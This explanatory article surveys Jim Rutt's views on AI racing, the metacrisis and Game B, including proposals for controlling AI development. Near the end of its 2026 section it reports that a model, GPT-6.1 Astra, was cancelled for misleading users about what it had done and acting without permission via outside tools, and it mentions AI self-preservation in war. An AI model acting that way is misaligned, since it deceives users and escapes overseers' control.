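# Jim Rutt on AI, the metacrisis and Game B

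## Who was Jim Rutt, and what do "metacrisis" and "Game B" mean?

Jim Rutt (1953–2026) was an American technology executive who spent the second half of his career asking whether present civilization can last. He thought it could not last, at least on its current course, and that artificial intelligence (AI) was bringing its end nearer. He and the entrepreneur Jordan Hall founded Game B, a loose movement that tries to work out a different kind of civilization.

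Rutt earned a management degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1975. From 1992 to 1999 he held a senior role in the multinational publisher Thomson's move onto the internet, according to Life Itself's *Jim Rutt*. Network Solutions, the company that ran the .com, .net and .org domain names, then hired him as chief executive, and in 2000 he negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign, near the peak of the dot-com boom. He left business the following year. From 2002 he worked at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, and he chaired it from 2009 to 2012.

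In June 2019 he started a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, and much of what he thought about civilization and AI is recorded only in long conversations there and on other people's shows. Rutt also chaired the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which works on testable theories of machine consciousness and ethical frameworks for AI. He was not opposed to AI, and around 2025, in *Me on Liv Beoree's WinWin Podcast*, he described a prototype he had built that used it to go through 117 newsletters a day and rank the articles by how much they would interest him.

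Rutt died on 27 May 2026, as the writer Jonathan Rowson (2026) noted in an obituary. The record of his views is therefore complete, except possibly for a book about Game B that he was still working on at the end of his life, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*.

### What he took from complexity science

Complexity science studies how complex wholes arise from simple parts. In an undated interview, Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt used the human body as his example. Atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, cells form tissues and organs, and organs form a person, who belongs to an ecosystem. New behaviour appears at each level, and effects are often out of proportion to their causes.

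Rutt said the main thing he gained from the field was modesty about forecasts. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, he recalled that at fourteen he had thought the mathematician Laplace might be right that anyone who knew the position and motion of every particle could calculate the whole future. He gave up that idea when he studied complexity. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until forecasts fail. A society is even harder to forecast because its members are strategic and change what they do in response to one another.

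This made him wary of the idea that anyone could "design" a civilization. Members of Game B's Facebook group argued at length over whether to say "design", "garden" or "grow", and Rutt thought the choice mattered.

It is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast of collapse. The two can be reconciled if the forecast is read as a claim that growth has to stop somewhere on a finite planet, even though nobody can say which disaster will come first, or when. But if complex systems are as unpredictable as Rutt held, nobody can rule out that the present one will adapt before it reaches that limit.

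### Game A, and what "self-terminating" means

Game A is the present social, political and economic order, which runs on rivalry. Rutt used the term constantly, but it came from Hall, and Rutt credited him when introducing it to listeners in August 2019 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 8*). Rutt also used "social operating system" to mean the institutions, norms and incentives that a civilization runs on.

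Writing around 2025, Rutt described Game A as driven by a loop in which people invest money to make more money. In his account, the return on money is the single signal that coordinates the whole economy, and since the 1920s firms have used psychology to create wants as well as to serve them. The loop needs exponential growth. He dated its start to about 1700, when 650 million people each consumed roughly a tenth of what a person consumes today, and he reckoned that humanity's impact then was under one percent of its present level. His arithmetic is right, since about a thirteenth of today's population times a tenth of today's consumption per person gives 0.8 percent. Over 325 years, that means impact grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year, doubling every 47 years.

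Hall's Game A is much older. In the August 2019 conversation he traced it to the period when farming began and described it as a solution to three problems: how to get a living from nature, how to beat rival groups, and how to keep people from defecting once a group is too big for everyone to know each other. Societies that solved all three absorbed or killed their neighbours, unless the neighbours fled or learned to do the same. Rutt largely went along with this at the time. He added that the step was hard to reverse because settled populations soon grew too dense to live by foraging again.

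The difference between the two datings matters because it changes what a successor has to do without. On Rutt's later account, that is a kind of economy that is three centuries old, while on Hall's it is the means by which people have always held large societies together.

A civilization is self-terminating if its normal working leads to its own collapse, even without an outside shock or anyone's malice. On The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019, Hall credited the wording to Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker on the future of civilization. Schmachtenberger had explained the mechanism on the show that summer (*Transcript of Episode 7*), using an argument he said the philosopher Forrest Landry had helped him understand. When lions evolve to run faster, they catch the slower gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and the two species stay roughly in balance. Tools break the balance because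 people can invent a bigger net or a better weapon far faster than fish or gazelles can evolve a response. Rivals copy and improve each new tool, so everyone's power keeps growing, and some of that power does harm. He concluded that rivalry multiplied by exponential technology ends in more harm than a finite world can absorb.

Rutt's version emphasizes ecology more. In November 2019 he said humanity was near the planet's long-term carrying capacity, or perhaps already past it. He expected population to peak at ten or eleven billion, so much of his worry was about consumption per person, as more people move towards a Western standard of living.

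### The metacrisis

"Metacrisis" refers to the idea that many global dangers share underlying causes and can't be solved one at a time. The term has no single author. Schmachtenberger developed the idea through "generator functions", the conditions that keep producing new dangers, and on The Jim Rutt Show in 2019 he gave perverse incentives as an example. If people can make money from farmed birds but not from wild ones, farms will spread over wild land. If war is more profitable than peace, somebody will have a reason to want war. If a government deals with one such danger but leaves the incentive in place, another will soon follow.

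Rowson wrote about the metacrisis in his essay "Tasting the Pickle" and discussed it on Rutt's podcast. Others use the word more loosely. Second Renaissance's *Many Names, One Ecosystem* lists it with "Great Turning" and "polycrisis" among the names that overlapping groups give to the present period. "Polycrisis" usually means that crises feed one another, whether or not they have a common root. Rutt used "metacrisis" to make the stronger claim that they do have one. Rivalry and bad incentives plausibly underlie both an arms race and an emptied fishery, but a natural pandemic or a volcanic eruption fits this claim less well.

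### How Game B began

Game B is the proposed successor to Game A, and the loose movement trying to work it out. Rutt told Denizen that the aim was a new social operating system for a whole civilization. *A Journey to GameB*, a course that draws on an essay he wrote in 2020, describes the goal as a self-organized, decentralized network of people that could last and keep adapting for a few hundred years or more. Game B has no sharper definition, which Rutt thought was right for a project still exploring its ideas.

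He dated his doubts about Game A to about 1994, when he was chief technology officer of a publishing multinational. He saw a growing wealth gap and a decline in social capital, and he came to think that exponential growth on a finite planet was a mistake, but he did not yet have a solution. Around 2008, after a trustees' meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, he talked for three or four hours with Hall, a new young trustee who had developed the DivX video format. They found that they saw things in much the same way and continued the conversation on and off for several years.

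In 2012 Rutt wrote the paper that the movement remembers as the "Rutt Doc". He described it to Denizen as 64 pages of loosely organized ideas about what was wrong with society and what might be done. America 2's *Part Six*, which draws on a September 2025 interview with him, describes it more narrowly as 65 pages on a new monetary system for the United States. The series is speculative, but its details of the founding come largely from Rutt. Hall read the paper first and brought in Bret Weinstein, an evolutionary biologist.

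An online group formed around the paper, and its members began to meet in Staunton, a small city in Virginia. Rutt remembered the first meeting as being in September 2012, with eight or nine people. America 2 and the film-maker Rebel Wisdom both put the gatherings in 2013. The dates could both be right if the group first met in autumn 2012 and held most of its other meetings the following year.

Their first plan was a political party, the Emancipation Party. They launched it in late 2012, when they had 25 or 30 core members. Its platform included a "citizenship wage", which Rutt equated with a universal basic income, along with a new monetary system, radical transparency and an end to the drug wars. Rutt remained proud of the ideas, but the party did not succeed. He thought the membership scheme was too complicated, and younger people suspected a scam when they heard they would have to pay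 dues.

"Game B" began as a whiteboard drawing of a ramp that would lead people to the party. Over the following months, the group lost interest in the party and the ramp became the project. Rutt explained that they had naively hoped to put the world right by attaching ten reforms to the existing nation-state and existing capitalism. They came to believe that society's institutions were adapting far more slowly than technology was changing, even as humanity approached the planet's limits, and that no party could solve this through legislation. Thor Muller, a technology entrepreneur, suggested Hall's phrase as the project's name. The group soon split into factions, and Rutt had wound it up by January 2014.

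Rutt and Hall founded Game B, with Weinstein as an early third, though accounts often confuse the founders with people who came later. Denizen's host, Jenny Stefanotti, calls Rutt and Hall the founders and says that Hall, Schmachtenberger and Landry took up the ideas after the first group had disbanded. Schmachtenberger's 2019 conversation with Rutt on The Jim Rutt Show supports her account. Schmachtenberger said that the two were just getting to know each other, and Rutt told him that Hall, Rutt and some others had come up with the early political programme several years before. Two people who had attended the same small meetings would be unlikely to say either thing to each other. America 2 also places Schmachtenberger and Landry in a later branch, which Rutt and Weinstein came to call the "San Diego interpretation". Given the roles of Hall and Weinstein, Rowson was fair to write that Game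 B was "by no means entirely Jim's idea".

### The argument in four steps

Rutt's argument about AI is spread over many conversations. It has four main steps, and their order here is reconstructed from several interviews.

1. Competition drives AI. On The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019 he called the race a game-theoretic trap, in which people who fear that China will get there first cut corners on safety.
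2. AI speeds up Game A. Rutt already thought in 2019 that new technologies were arriving far faster than they had thirty years before, and AI adds to the pace of a system that was heading for its limits anyway.
3. Government cannot keep up. This was the lesson he drew from the Emancipation Party, well before the present boom in AI.
4. The system itself must therefore change. If rivalry produces the danger, rules that leave the rivalry in place will not remove it.

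One can accept the first three steps and still doubt the fourth. Rutt raised that objection in 2019, when he played the sceptic with Schmachtenberger on The Jim Rutt Show. He suggested that it might be enough to repair liberal democracy by breaking the hold of money on politics and making firms pay for all the damage they do to shared resources. Schmachtenberger called this formally impossible. Earlier in the conversation, he had given one reason: strong economic interests end up shaping the laws that should restrain them. That happens often, but the fourth step follows only if it happens nearly every time.

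## Why did Rutt think competition stops anyone from slowing AI down?

The first step of Rutt's argument is that competition drives AI. This depends on what he called the multipolar trap, in which competition pushes every party into a risky move that none of them wants. He explained the trap in March 2024 in *Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show.

Rutt began with the example of war. He thought no war since 1870 had left anyone economically better off, so no sensible government should want one. But if one country prepares for war, its neighbour has to prepare too, and then so do their other neighbours, so they all pay for armies even if none of them meant any harm.

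Rutt said that advanced AI was "absolutely" a case of the same thing, and cited the usual example of the United States and China. The United States might want to slow down for fear of accidentally going from AI that matches humans at almost everything to superintelligence, which outperforms them at every cognitive task. The standard reply is that China would not slow down, and that America would be doomed if China got there first. Rutt thought there was, unfortunately, some truth in this.

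His third case was commercial artists. Artists who adopt image generators such as Midjourney will outcompete those who don't. The rest will either keep only their highest-paying clients or leave the business.

The artists are a weaker example than the armies. An artist who starts using Midjourney puts rivals under pressure but endangers nobody, and customers get cheaper pictures. That is ordinary competition, however painful. An arms race is worse because it makes the racers themselves less safe. The AI race resembles an arms race only if it endangers the people racing, as Rutt believed it did.

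### A worked example

The trap can be modeled as a game in which two developers each choose to be cautious or to race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer, and the other faces the same numbers. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Rutt.

| Stakes | Own choice | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Be cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Race | 4 | 1 |
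| Raised by AI | Be cautious | 3 | −5 |
| Raised by AI | Race | 10 | 1 |

At ordinary stakes, racing is better whatever the rival does. It brings 4 instead of 3 against a cautious rival and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been cautious.

Suppose some authority penalizes anyone who races. Racing gains a developer exactly 1 in either case, so any penalty above 1 makes caution the better choice.

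AI raises the stakes because the winner might gain a decisive lead. A lone racer now gets 10 and the developer left behind gets −5. Racing scores 7 more than caution against a cautious rival and 6 more against a racing one, so a penalty on racing has to exceed 7 before caution is better in both cases. "AI deepens the trap" can therefore mean that the penalty needed to keep everyone cautious has gone up, here from 1 to 7.

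Rutt also thought that AI speeds up the trap. In *Forrest Landry Part 2*, a spring 2023 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he argued that AI would be dangerous even if nobody misused it or built a superintelligence, because it gives more power to firms and states that already force one another into bad moves. He credited Landry with the point that this competition could itself produce a superintelligence, by accident or on purpose. Landry's example was the war in Ukraine, where both sides have reason to build weapons that need less human control. A machine ordered to win a war also has reason to survive and make more of itself.

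In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, an episode from October 2025, Rutt explained why he did not expect a government to impose the penalty. He saw two linked traps, with firms racing for money and states racing for power. Since Prussia beat France in 1870, he said, better technology and a stronger economy have been good predictors of who wins contests between states, so states want their AI firms to go as fast as possible. A government could fine its own firms heavily enough to stop them, but that would weaken it against its rivals, and no authority stands above the states to fine them all. This is the strongest part of Rutt's case because it explains why fines, which work on polluters, might fail on AI.

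### Do open models add racers?

On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2024, Rutt called it an open question whether developers should publish their models for anyone to run or keep them closed. But he said his heart was with open source because he did not trust small, closed organizations. He would not trust the Chinese army with such a system, and he trusted the US National Security Agency only a little more.

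In March 2023 an open letter asked the leading laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Rutt told Landry that he had signed it, although he did not expect a pause to happen. He reasoned that open models were not yet as good as GPT-4, so a pause would not bind their makers and might give them time to catch up. One company would then be less likely to take most of the winnings.

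Openness adds racers, since a newcomer can start from a published model instead of building one, and the more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them stay cautious. If each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of staying cautious, the chance that all of them do is about 90 percent for two developers and 36 percent for twenty. But openness also makes winning less valuable. If rivals can copy the leader's model within months, the lone racer never gets the full 10, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

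Which effect is larger depends on the danger. If the main worry is that one company or government will dominate everyone else, Rutt's preference makes sense. If the worry is that any sufficiently advanced model could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it, more competitors make things worse. Rutt signed the letter because a pause would help those trailing the leading companies, which also shows why the leaders distrust pauses.

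Landry doubted that openness would keep power dispersed for long. When Rutt compared language models to the personal computer and the early internet, which had given power to people at the edges, Landry replied that Facebook and Google had come next.

### Ways out

Landry did not think anyone could win the race safely. He relied on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. He concluded that nobody can establish that an advanced AI will stay aligned with human interests, even roughly and for a short time. Rutt answered that engineers can't guarantee a bridge either, but they can reduce the risk until it is acceptable, and that developers could send a model a million test inputs and study the outputs. Landry objected that a model's outputs affect the world and later training, so past tests stop being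 a guide. Feedback is a real difficulty, but the theorem does not prove his conclusion. It rules out a method that works for all programs, and leaves open whether people can show that a particular one is safe.

Landry proposed a cultural way out. He distinguished institutions, which run on transactions and hierarchy, from communities, which run on care, and he wanted governance built from small groups that could make wise choices on a large scale. Rutt agreed with the direction, which was close to Game B's, but objected to the timing. He guessed that at most a few hundred thousand people were working on anything similar, while he expected unimaginably stronger AI by 2027 or 2028. He suggested that humanity should perhaps just stop until it had grown up, comparing it to twelve-year-olds who have found their grandfather's machine gun in the attic. Landry hoped that people would come to see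 what they were losing, but feared that they might rise up only after a totalitarian state had made it too late. Neither explained how a culture of care would restrain a rival who did not share it.

Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted governments to ban the race to superintelligence. He compared the developers to five people roped together, walking towards a cliff on a foggy night. Each step brings money and military advantage, but nobody knows how far away the edge is, and if one goes over they all die.

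The incentives change if racing endangers both developers. Suppose that any race, whether one developer or both take part, carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to each. At the raised stakes, a lone racer can then expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, which is worse than the 3 from mutual caution, so neither developer wants to start. But if one is already racing, the other can expect −14.5 from caution and −9.1 from racing, so it still does better to join in. Two developers who understand this risk can stay cautious without penalty, provided that each can see that the other has not started. If they put the risk below about 6 percent, each again expects to do better by racing, whatever the other does.

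This is close to what Soares argued. He recalled that Elon Musk had put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 25 percent. Soares thought both figures were too low. He believed political leaders had the power to stop the race but did not yet know about the danger. Rutt replied that nobody can be sure of being the first to step forward, since a secret programme might already exist.

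The treaty Soares proposed would set up an international body to monitor the specialized chips that AI needs, limit the size of new training runs, and ban much of the research into AI smarter than any human. Anyone could keep up to about eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which he valued at more than $100,000, in one place without monitoring. He answered the complaint that this sounded like tyranny by saying that governments already forbid people to enrich uranium at home. He also pointed to the treaties after the First World War in which rival navies agreed to cut back on warships. Those treaties are a fair precedent, although they broke down in the 1930s after Japan withdrew.

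Rutt tentatively concluded that the ban was a mistake. He said the two traps made it very unlikely to succeed, and campaigning for it would take effort away from nearer dangers, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon. He proposed instead a "priesthood of the power supply", whose members would supervise every facility that could generate a megawatt or more, and the power going into any data centre with more than eight H100s. If they thought someone was doing something dangerous, they could use cryptographic codes to cut power to data centres and then, if necessary, to a region or the whole world.

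One advantage of his plan over a ban is that countries could go on competing until an emergency. But they would first have to hand control of their electricity to an outside body, and states that won't accept a limit on chips seem unlikely to accept that. A single large wind turbine generates more than a megawatt, so that body would also have a great many generators to supervise. Earlier in the conversation, Rutt had recalled estimating with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a different kind of AI might reach human level on about a thousand ordinary processor cores, using less than a megawatt. Such a machine would need no H100s and could run on a generator too small for the plan to cover. Rutt admitted that his plan would be almost as hard to agree on as a ban. Soares thought it even less likely to work, and said that people who favour a ban should ask for one first and discuss substitutes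 afterwards.

Rutt returned to the problem in April 2026 with Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes programmes about competition and risk. In *ted talk on moloch and ai*, Boeree used "Moloch" as another name for the multipolar trap and called it a threat to the safe development of AI. The Jim Rutt Show's *Liv Boeree on Poker, Moloch, and the Art of Finding Win-Wins* (2026) added a second danger, "Norma", which stands for centralization and authoritarian control. Each danger can feed the other, because fear of a race makes people accept a strong central power, and rivals then compete to become it.

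Boeree and Rutt discussed two things that might avoid both. One was the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation for generations without the state or private owners taking over. Her cases are evidence that rivalry does not always ruin what people share. But her communities were mostly small and their members could watch one another, which is much harder for states with secret laboratories. The other was zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could use one to show that it had kept a training run within an agreed limit while keeping its model secret. That would help rivals check one another, which they must do if they are to be cautious, but it could not reveal an undeclared data centre.

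### Restraint and racing in 2026

The best test so far of Rutt's claim came a few months after his death. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Isaac (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to agree.

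The agreement does not refute Rutt, because developers in a multipolar trap would all prefer mutual caution and lose nothing by saying so. Amodei did ask for independent auditors and global rules, which could change developers' incentives. But within days the industry had split over a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, within about two weeks of Altman's statement, according to the dates in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

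Then, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

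So competition does not force a company to release everything it builds, and OpenAI was able to hold a model back without a new civilization. But a model that misleads its users is also a bad product, and releasing it might have hurt OpenAI more than waiting. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that served its customers well but endangered everybody else. OpenAI also kept developing stronger models, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in his newsletter *AI #195*.

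Rising investment suggests that AI companies will keep racing. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports company plans that put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $740 billion for 2026. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A company that has borrowed to build data centres has more to lose by slowing down, so it would take a larger penalty to stop it. But huge data centres are hard to hide, which would help the inspectors Soares wanted.

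In September, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* that the United States and China would also open talks on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Donald Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Talks are valuable if both governments think a race could destroy them, because each then mainly needs to know that the other has not started one. If they think the danger is small and the prize large, guardrails without inspections or penalties will change very little. Rutt's premise that China would keep going if America slowed down remains untested, because America has not slowed down.

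## How did he think AI shortens the time civilization has left?

Rutt thought AI could be dangerous even if it never turned on its makers, because it makes everything else happen faster. On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2024, he told his guest host, Vance Crowe, that Game A was going to destroy itself with or without AI. It might do so with nanotechnology, by overheating the planet, or by accidentally creating a virus that killed half the people it infected. His rough guess was that Game A might have as long as 60 years before one of these disasters happened. If AI doubled the pace, it might have only 30.

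The 60 years and the doubling were both suppositions, but Rutt had two pieces of evidence that things were speeding up. Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI models, had announced its Blackwell design two days earlier. It was also offering software to help its suppliers design components and its customers design more efficient data centres. Rutt called this a triple speed-up because the suppliers, the chips and the data centres would all improve at once.

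He also cited his own work as evidence. He had written most of a program that helps screenwriters draft films, and ChatGPT had made the writing at least three times faster. He estimated that the program cut the work on a two-hour script from perhaps 500 hours to about 20, although the results were only at the level of a junior professional and needed much human help. He argued that if software costs a third as much to write, firms will automate things that were not worth automating before.

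Both examples come from computing, and a threefold gain in one task can make little difference to a larger project. If programming is a tenth of the work of bringing a product to market, tripling its speed shortens the whole by about 7 percent. Rutt's point about automation is a partial reply, since cheap software also speeds up the other nine tenths. But that speedup takes longer, and fast programming is weak evidence about how quickly farms, mines or fishing fleets will grow.

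### Testing the arithmetic

The table below is an illustration and does not come from Rutt. In this example, civilization can absorb 60 units of risk before disaster strikes, and it now takes on one unit a year.

| Effect of AI | Units of risk per year | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60 |
| Every danger moves twice as fast | 2 | 30 |
| Half of the danger moves twice as fast | 1.5 | 40 |
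| Every danger moves twice as fast, but defences become 1.5 times as effective | 1.33 | 45 |
| Dangers and defences both double | 1 | 60 |
| Every danger speeds up by 5 percent a year | 1, rising | 28 |

Rutt's figure of 30 years holds only if AI speeds up every danger and no defence. His own examples don't fit this assumption well. AI could help someone design a virus, but it could also help others design the vaccine, and the carbon dioxide already in the air will warm the planet at the same pace however software develops. But he did not think the speed-up would stop at double, and the last row shows that a modest acceleration shortens the time just as much if it continues.

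Even if Rutt's numbers were right, they would not give a date for disaster, because real accidents don't happen on a fixed schedule. If disaster has a 1 in 60 chance of happening each year, the average wait is still 60 years, but there is a 40 percent chance that it comes within 30. Doubling the yearly risk raises that chance to 64 percent.

A shorter time is worse only if people can't also respond faster. If they could reform their institutions twice as fast, they would get as much done in 30 years as they otherwise would in 60. Rutt's worry makes most sense if reform depends on people changing their habits and learning to trust one another, which AI does not obviously speed up.

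### Schmachtenberger's version

In Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), Rutt credited Schmachtenberger with the idea that AI speeds up Game A. As Rutt retold it, AI brings more new products, better marketing and more efficient factories and supply chains. The economy therefore damages the biosphere sooner, and Game B has less time to grow. The figures of 60 and 30 years appear to be Rutt's own.

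In *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, Nate Hagens introduced a 2023 conversation with Schmachtenberger on his podcast about energy, ecology and the economy. He asked how AI adds to the separate dangers and also accelerates the whole dynamic behind the metacrisis. He thought the environmental risk went far beyond the energy and materials the machines use.

More efficient factories can use less material for each product, so they do more damage only if output grows faster than efficiency improves. Rutt expected output to keep growing because no state could risk falling behind its rivals.

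In 2023 he was not convinced that the overall effect would be bad. He told Clearer Thinking that Schmachtenberger and Tristan Harris, another proponent of the idea, underestimated how much AI would help people outside the centres of power, including those working on alternatives to Game A. He recalled that the personal computer had destroyed almost every older computer company except IBM, and that the internet had ruined newspapers. He thought it quite possible that AI would strengthen the alternatives enough to outweigh the acceleration. Nine months later, talking with Crowe, he called the acceleration a very serious and perhaps existential risk and did not mention that AI might also strengthen the alternatives.

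His examples from 2023 give little reason for optimism. Microsoft and Apple grew up with the personal computer and became two of the largest companies in the world, but they pursued the same return on money as the firms they had overtaken, so Game A continued.

### Nine risks

Acceleration was one of nine risks that Rutt described on The Jim Rutt Show. He began with eight and then realized that he had added one without renumbering the list. These are the nine that can be made out, roughly in the order they came up:

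1. A superintelligence kills or enslaves humanity.
2. Governments can't make sensible laws about AI.
3. People use existing AI to do harm, through surveillance, scams, personalized propaganda or biological weapons.
4. The multipolar trap pushes everyone into dangerous moves.
5. People lose skills that they hand over to machines.
6. Workers lose their jobs, and inequality grows.
7. A "flood of sludge" fills the internet with cheap text made to capture attention and sell advertising.
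8. Epistemic decay sets in, so that society can no longer tell what is true.
9. Game A speeds up.

In 2023 he gave Clearer Thinking a list of six AI risks, but two were no longer on his list by the following spring. One was Landry's fear that data centres, chip factories and power plants would take over more and more living space over a century or longer, which Rutt had doubted from the start. The other was that AI assistants and virtual worlds would put more layers between people and reality. In 2023 he considered this risk severe and fairly near-term, but he would not name a single worst risk.

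### Why he put bad judgement above superintelligence

In 2024 Rutt told Crowe that the combination most likely to cause a very serious mistake was epistemic decay and a system of government designed in 1787.

Rutt was ranking the risks by likelihood, and superintelligence could still do more damage. An AI slightly more capable than any human might design a better successor, which would do the same, until the latest version was a thousand times as capable. He had never heard a convincing account of how humanity would survive if that took only hours or months. But this process would have to start from an AI that did not yet exist, whereas he thought epistemic decay was well under way.

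Several of his other risks add to this one. Language models make it easy to produce web pages that promise a recipe and never get to it, and they can also produce endless versions of a conspiracy theory. Developers then train the next models on a web that contains all this. Meanwhile, people lose some of the skills they would need to see through it. Rutt had noticed that people who grew up with calculators often could not estimate how large a quantity was, a skill they may not have known they were giving up. He wondered whether someone who always lets a model write the outline can still break a complicated idea into steps.

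A public in that condition has to choose a government, and Rutt had little faith in that government. The framers wrote the US Constitution for about three million people, when the largest American company had 100 employees and a letter took five or six weeks to get from New York to London. He had watched members of Congress ask embarrassing questions about social media, a far simpler subject than AI. He put the chance that a senator could make intelligent decisions about his list close to zero. Unless people fixed government, he said, they had very little hope of dealing with any of the other risks. He thought some would be tempted to let AI write the laws instead, which he hoped would never be necessary but thought might be.

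This explains the ranking well, because a society without good judgement would probably fail to control anything on the list, though even good judgement might not be enough to control a superintelligence.

His evidence that judgement is declining is weaker. He said society seemed to be getting worse at carrying things out, but he did not know whether anyone could measure the decline. His main example was the change in attitudes to vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thought would have been impossible before the internet. But mass distrust of vaccines is much older than the internet. Tens of thousands of people marched through Leicester in 1885 against compulsory smallpox vaccination, and in 1898 Parliament allowed parents to refuse it. AI may still make such movements easier to start and harder to counter.

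The age of the Constitution is not a very good explanation either. Americans have since created agencies to regulate drugs, aircraft and nuclear power, and France, whose constitution dates from 1958, does not seem much readier for superintelligence. Rutt was more convincing when he said that government is always behind. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the law did not come into force until August 2024. If AI also speeds up everything that governments have to regulate, they will fall further behind.

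### Do the dangers share a root?

Schmachtenberger's version assumes that the dangers share something that AI can accelerate. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, questioned this by going back to "Meditations on Moloch", an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander gives 14 examples of systems producing results nobody wants. The essay suggests that all 14 are multipolar traps, but Wilberg found no single dynamic common to them all. He distinguished perverse incentives, races, and evolutionary selection, in which whatever spreads best wins even if people value something else.

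Wilberg also offered the best reply to his own objection. He pointed out that some of the examples combine all three dynamics, so it makes sense to speak of one system that contains them, and that AI accelerates them while making other dangers worse. This is enough to support Rutt's claim that AI shortens the time civilization has left, since AI can do that whether it speeds up one process or three separate ones. But it doesn't show that people can't solve the dangers one at a time.

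Dealing with dangers one by one can work, as long as people fix old problems faster than they create new ones. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty worked without a new civilization. But manufacturers switched to substitutes, many of which were powerful greenhouse gases, so solving one problem helped to create another, much as Schmachtenberger would have predicted. Governments amended the treaty in 2016 to phase down those gases too. AI makes this approach harder if it speeds up the problems more than the repairs.

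### How his forecasts changed

In June 2023 Rutt thought the consensus was that AI as capable as humans in almost every field was perhaps 20 years away. In March 2024 his own estimate was 10 to 20 years, or between 2034 and 2044, and he doubted those who expected it within five. That does not fit easily with his 30 years, because human-level AI would arrive well before they ran out in 2054, and it is hard to see why Game A would then continue at only twice its old speed.

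In October 2025 Rutt still doubted that language models alone would reach superintelligence, though he was not certain. He had noticed that August that the two best models, under his supervision, could reason about scientific theory roughly as well as an average doctoral student. Earlier models had not come close. He told Soares that models able both to write code and to do original science might find a better design for AI, and he called this the "keyhole" through which AI might take off.

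Soares expected something similar. Chatbots at the time could manage tasks that take a person half an hour but not thirty hours. He thought they might still find a slightly better AI design, though clumsily and at great expense, and that an AI built on that design could then find the next one. He could not rule out that this would happen within a year or two, but if it needed three insights and each took six years, it would take 18 years.

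In his later *Worldviews* episode, Rutt spoke of humanity having to "make it through the next hundred years or so", but he gave no new estimate of how long civilization had left. The phrase describes how long the danger might last, and is compatible with a disaster in 30 years. He also suggested that human-level AI and superintelligence might be a third great transition, after language and science. In the last months of his life he arranged another dialogue about AI and existential risk with Life Itself, which planned to release it as a tribute after his death.

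Rutt had less evidence about the rest of the economy. On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2024, he noted that American unemployment had been below 4 percent for more than two years, so AI did not yet seem to be eliminating jobs. He still expected it to widen inequality. A firm can write software many times faster and still wait just as long for a building permit or a clinical trial.

Rutt could therefore point to acceleration in software, chips and scientific reasoning, but not in Game A as a whole. This suggests that dangers from laboratories, such as superintelligence and perhaps engineered viruses, are the most likely to arrive early. There is much less support for the idea that AI is already pushing the whole economy towards the planet's limits faster. On this evidence, the table row in which half of the danger doubles in speed is a better guess than the row that gives 30 years.

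## What does Game B propose instead, and how has it fared?

Rutt concludes that the system itself must change, and Game B was his attempt to describe a replacement. A wiki written by volunteers says Game B would be self-organizing, network-oriented, decentralized and "metastable", or able to keep changing for a very long time without breaking apart. When Denizen's host read this list to Rutt and Hall, Hall said neither founder had worked on the wiki. He thought the way volunteers had put it together was closer to Game B than anything on its pages.

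### Small communities, linked together

Game B's basic unit is a community of about 150 people, the Dunbar number. Rutt told Denizen that forager bands rarely grew past that size without splitting, because nobody can keep track of many more people. He thought a Game B community might reach up to ten times the Dunbar number, though on his own show he spoke of one or two times.

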